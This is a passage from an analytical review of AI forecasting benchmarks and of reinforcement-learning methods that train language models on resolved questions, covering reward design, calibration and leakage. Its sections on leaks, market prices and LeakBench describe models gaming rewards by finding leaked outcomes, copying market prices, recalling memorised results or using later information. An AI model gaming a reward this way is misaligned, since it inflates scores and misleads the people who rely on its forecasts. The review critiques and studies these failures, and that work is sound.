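They ran the year six times and compared the results with real papers from the same months. The simulated papers were more similar to one another than the real ones were. They also became less novel as the year went on when compared with everything already in the record, including earlier simulated papers. This decline largely disappeared when the comparison included only real papers from before the simulation. GPT-5 was therefore increasingly repeating what it had written earlier in the simulation, rather than returning to older research.

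Ai2 blames the writing step, because the predicted teams and starting papers were more varied than the real ones. That is probably part of the reason, but the simulation also left out much of what changes the direction of real research, such as surprising experimental results and newly released models to study. GPT-5 may have repeated itself partly because it had no such developments to write about.

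### ForeSci: deciding what to work on

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can decide what to research next, using 500 tasks in four areas of AI. In each task, an agent predicts which research direction will gain momentum, identifies the obstacle holding a topic back, ranks possible projects, or picks the conference that suits a piece of work. Agents can use only a frozen set of papers from before the forecast date, which is 30 September 2025 for most tasks. The answer key comes from later papers.

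Three kinds of research agent, each run on four models including GPT-5.2, gave more persuasive answers than the same models answering directly. A program trained on human ratings estimated persuasiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose from about 0.60 to 0.65. Agreement with later research rose less, from about 0.62 to 0.64.

Agents sometimes found the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One agent running on Qwen3-235B scored 0.89 for backing up its claims but 0.20 for agreement with later research. It ranked a project on testing AI in physical environments last because the tools were immature, but in the answer key the project was the top priority for that same reason.

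Tian and colleagues then made agents check their reasoning before answering, for example by separating the cause of a problem from its symptoms. This improved agreement with later research by 0.028, slightly more than the average gain from using an agent at all.

### Attention and quality

Citations and awards measure what researchers notice and admire, which may not be what is true or important. A paper can collect citations because its authors are well known, because it offers a useful dataset, or because other people are refuting it. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can look up a paper's citation count, but not the quality of its ideas.

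PreScience suggests that a system can forecast a paper's citations moderately well from reputation, without the paper's text. A program given only figures such as the authors' past citations and those of the works they built on predicted how papers would rank by citations with a correlation of 0.37. One given only the title and abstract reached 0.46, and combining these with the text of related papers gave 0.51.

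Relying on authors' reputations is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a research field will behave, because reputation affects citations. It becomes a problem when people treat the score as a measure of scientific judgement, which the subtitle of Proof of Time, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Scientific Idea Judgments*, encourages. The citation and award questions include the authors' names. Running them again without the names would show how much of a model's accuracy comes from recognising famous people.

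Proof of Time also measures attention very early. Ye and colleagues write that what often matters most is whether an idea stands the test of time, but they collected the citation counts in November 2025, about three months after the ACL conference. For fairness, they compare papers from the same conference, but one paper may have been online as a preprint for months longer than another. PreScience handles this better by counting every paper's citations over its first 12 months, although a year is still short for an idea that takes a decade to catch on.

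ForeSci has a similar problem, because its answer key rewards choosing the direction other researchers took, and they may have been following a fashion. Predicting experimental results is a closer test of what is true, but it can't show whether an experiment was worth doing.

Using these forecasts to allocate money or attention would make the problem worse. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that language models reproduce existing citation patterns and sometimes exaggerate them. If funders relied on a model that favoured well-known authors, those authors would get more support and probably more citations, and the benchmark would then count the model's forecasts as correct.

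## Training forecasters on questions already resolved

Resolved questions can train a forecaster as well as test one. Researchers use each forecast's score as a reward and adjust the model's weights so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. This is reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check answers immediately. Forecasts on resolved questions can be checked just as quickly, but a good forecast is a probability and the recorded outcome is only yes or no.

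### How an outcome becomes a reward

Most projects use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the AI company DeepSeek. For each question, it works as follows.

1. The model reads the question and some documents published before the forecast date.
2. It reasons in writing and gives a probability. It does this several times, often four or eight, and the answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random.
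3. The software looks up the recorded outcome and rewards each answer with a proper score, usually the Brier score with a minus sign so that higher is better.
4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the text of above-average answers more likely and that of below-average answers less likely.

Suppose a model gives four probabilities that UK growth would exceed 0.6%, namely 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The question resolved No, so the rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, which average −0.21. The adjustment favours 0.1 most, even if 0.3 was the best reading of the evidence on 1 July.

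*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is one in six, but that answer never gets the highest reward, which goes to an answer of 100% if the die lands on six and 0% if it doesn't.

Honest probabilities win only on average. Take ten questions that look equally likely to resolve Yes, of which seven do.

| | Reward for answering 0.70 | Reward for answering 0.95 |
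|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven Yes questions | −0.09 | −0.0025 |
| Each of the three No questions | −0.49 | −0.9025 |
| Average over all ten | −0.21 | −0.27 |

The overconfident answer gets a better reward than 0.70 on seven questions out of ten, but it loses so much on the other three that its average is worse. Training therefore favours 0.70 only if it accounts for the size of each reward.

Standard GRPO loses this information because, after step 4, it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one answer of 0.70 and one of 0.95, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their rewards. Over the ten questions, 0.95 gets +1 seven times and −1 three times, so training makes the model overconfident.

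Levy tried to avoid the noise of single outcomes by rewarding models for matching the current price on Polymarket. After training on 512 heavily traded questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. That comparison favours the small model, which was trained to match the price. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a blog post about a later project, reports that training on prices generalises poorly to other kinds of question. Its author suspects that heavily traded questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find somebody else's forecast instead of making its own.

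### Training on Polymarket outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random forecast date and gave the model news headlines from before that date. After training with standard GRPO, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would mention Ukraine at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron, the model described this as improbable and gave it a probability of 0.000.

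When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. But the model began switching to Chinese mid-sentence or lapsing into gibberish, so they added penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. For a second round of training, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

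The table gives results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model about as accurate as o1 and better calibrated. When the test questions were open, o1 was a leading model. Only the ReMax version's lead over o1 is statistically significant, and combining seven forecasts probably accounts for part of that lead. All the models remained well behind the market.

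Turtel and colleagues also simulated a bet of one share on every test question, buying Yes when the model's forecast was above the market price and No when it was below. They added a cent per share for costs. The ReMax version made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money, because a bet only has to be on the right side of the price. Suppose the price implies 50%, the true chance is 60% and the model's forecast is 90%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25, but a Yes share bought for 51 cents is worth 60 cents on average. Nearly all of the ReMax version's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. When the price was far from 50%, betting against the market worked no better than chance.

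The simulated profits call for some caution because even the untrained model made money. The market may have been that easy to beat, but leaked headlines or out-of-date prices could produce the same result. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to remove test questions whose headlines revealed later information, but Alur and colleagues found that such checks can miss leaks. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the work, has since acknowledged the risk of "subtle leakage" in tests on past questions. Its *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* reports that a newer model beat every other language model the company tested on accuracy, calibration and profit. The company sells training for forecasting models, so it has a stake in the result.

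A follow-up suggests that the method also works with fewer questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 automatically generated questions. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a model seven times its size. The median of seven forecasts from the original model scored 0.239, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. However, the test forecasts start in February 2025, two months before Qwen3 came out, and its developer gives no official knowledge cutoff. The model's original training data could have included some early outcomes, although its score before the forecasting training suggests that it retained few of them.

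### OpenForesight: questions written from news articles

Prediction markets offer a limited number of questions, and most of them are yes-or-no, so a model can get half of them right with bad reasoning. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues instead wrote questions with short written answers. One asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). They built their training set, OpenForesight, as follows.

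1. They collected 248,321 articles that five news outlets had published between June 2023 and April 2025.
2. DeepSeek V3 wrote about three questions per article, each with some background, resolution rules and an answer taken word for word from the article.
3. Llama 4 Maverick rejected questions that the article didn't clearly settle, then chose the best remaining question from each article. This left 157,260.
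4. The same model looked for the answer in the question, background and rules, and replaced any revealing details with general wording. An exact text search then removed questions that still contained the answer.
5. The researchers dropped numerical answers and events from before 2024, which left 52,183 questions.

The fourth step was essential because more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, although DeepSeek V3 had been told to avoid this. When Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. Goel and colleagues later used the same method to write FutureSim's questions.

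The model got each question with up to five passages from a frozen news archive, all published at least a month before the resolution date. Providing five passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points in tests on several models.

The model gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is correct. As in FutureSim, the score is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. When this score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. On a hard question where the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with *q* = 0.1 scores only 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

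Chandak and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't encourage exaggeration, because it is the same whatever probability the model states.

The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better probability score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions from May to August 2025. Its accuracy was higher than Qwen3-235B's but slightly below that of some other large models. GPT-OSS-120B clearly outperformed it on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

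Much of the improvement seems to come from better confidence estimates. In one experiment with 207 questions, training raised the model's accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and its average score from −0.009 to 0.086. Before training, the model would have scored 0.037 if it had assigned 19.3% confidence to every answer, so it was overconfident. After training, assigning 22.4% confidence to every answer would have scored only 0.050, so the model must also have become better at assigning higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right.

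Training on forecasting also made OpenForecaster-8B better calibrated than the original model on three tests unrelated to forecasting. SimpleQA tests factual recall, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are sets of exam-style questions. The trained model could therefore be more reliable at declining questions it would probably get wrong.

The evidence that training made long-range forecasts more consistent is weaker. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but its detailed results give 15% and 4%. The trained model did worse on one check, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

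### FutureWorld: waiting for the outcome

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaks by training models on questions that had not yet been resolved. At 20:00 each day, its software gave the models up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The models searched the live web and made their forecasts. At 20:30 the next day, the software looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the models' weights.

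Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. Unlike the models that Turtel and Chandak trained, they could learn what to search for, because the training also applied to the searches they wrote.

The system produces usable questions slowly. On average, about 36% of questions had no published outcome by the following evening, and Han and colleagues discarded them. At that rate, the system yields about 320 usable questions a day and would take more than five months to produce a set as large as OpenForesight. Questions that resolve overnight also provide little information about forecasting months ahead.

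Live search allows a different shortcut. Han and colleagues didn't block prediction markets, so a model could earn a good reward by looking up the market's price and repeating it.

### Why leaks do more harm in training

A leak in a test raises the model's score without changing the model. In training, the model is rewarded for using the leak, so it becomes more likely to look for others.

Suppose a model researches the UK growth question with a faulty date filter. In one attempt it searches for economists' forecasts and answers 0.40, for a reward of −0.16. In another it searches for "UK second-quarter growth result", finds the August figure and answers 0.02, for a reward of almost zero. Training then favours the second search, which is useless for forecasting a real future event because there is no result to find. The model may also have learned to rely on anything that looks like a result.

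The OpenForesight experiment is the clearest evidence of this harm, since unfiltered questions made the model worse. *LeakBench* (2026) found a similar problem in AI agents that build models of patients' medical risk. When the agents optimised their score, they tended to use information recorded after the time of the prediction.

Training can also reward a model for remembering outcomes. In a cricket-betting task in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the model won 61.8% of its bets, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. According to the paper, this is consistent with the model having read about the matches in its original training. If so, rewarding those bets would teach it to recall results rather than judge teams.

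Researchers often check their training questions less carefully than their test questions. Turtel and colleagues describe the o3 check only for the test set. Because newspapers sometimes report events late, Chandak and colleagues searched for the true date of each test event, but they skipped this step for the training set to save money. They also consider it acceptable that some training questions may cover events Qwen3 already knew about. If only the training set has leaks, they probably make the training look less effective than it could be. If the same leak is in both sets, the model learns to exploit it in training and scores higher on the test as a result.

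### Separating training questions from test questions

Every training question should resolve before the first test forecast, because a question that resolves later can reveal the outcome of a test question. Suppose a model is tested on forecasting UK second-quarter growth from 1 July, and its training set includes a September question about interest rates. If the documents for that question mention growth of 0.4%, the model may learn the answer to the test question.

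Turtel and colleagues followed this rule, but the forecasting company Mantic did not. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, in the middle of that period. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Some of that gain could come from training questions that postdate the test, and the post describes no check for this.

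The order of questions within the training set seems to matter less. Turtel and colleagues trained on their questions in date order, and only once because they found that repeating questions caused severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues trained on theirs five times and, in a separate comparison, found no notable difference between date order and random order.

A large training set can also contain much less information than the same number of independent questions would. If the outcomes of any two of *n* questions have correlation *ρ*, the average outcome is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With 100 questions about one war and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. If a ceasefire settles most of the questions, training rewards a lucky guess about the ceasefire dozens of times. Sampling eight answers per question doesn't help, because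 all eight are scored against the same outcome.

Han and colleagues reduce the overlap by grouping similar questions and keeping one from each group. OpenForesight keeps one question per article, though several articles may cover the same event. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues limit each event's forecast dates to roughly the square root of its length in days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. A 49-day event therefore gets seven forecasts instead of 49. They also put each event entirely in either the training set or the test set, and leave out events that cross the boundary between them.

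### Training agents to do their own research

Mantic, like Turtel and Chandak, gathered the documents before training began, so the model could learn to weigh evidence but not to find it. Wang and colleagues tested two calibration specialists on FABench and found that good calibration can't make up for missing evidence. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* also reports that progress stopped at a level that depended on how much information the stored summaries contained.

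That author then built a "cached internet" for training. The model's searches go to a news archive and old versions of Wikipedia, and its requests for web pages go to the Wayback Machine, which stores past copies of websites. After training with this setup, DeepSeek V3.1 beat larger commercial models on 100 past Metaculus questions. It also won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus contests in March 2026. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, and a few training questions resolved after the test questions had begun to open.

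In September 2026, Ye and colleagues trained an agent inside Forecast-Dojo's frozen archive, using imitation instead of rewards. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned to reproduce the research and forecasts of one with 235 billion. The smaller model's Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and it made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes scores 0.771, so most of the improvement only brought the model level with that baseline.

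In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with rewards based on the outcomes. The model did its own searches on the live web, with filters to remove later information. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than any of the models, though Afifi and colleagues present their result as beating the frontier models. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded any that were nearly settled according to market prices, but the market itself scored 0.189.

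Training did get the model to answer nearly every question, up from 79%, and it reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also made fewer search attempts, 2.25 per question instead of 3.8, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as better discipline. It may instead have learned that searching seldom helped behind this filter. In one published example, the question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter blocked both pages the model tried to open, and one of its searches returned only an article from 2024. The model gave a probability of 20% and the question resolved No, so it got a good Brier score of 0.04 with almost no current evidence. An agent that learns to search less under these conditions may search too little on the open web.
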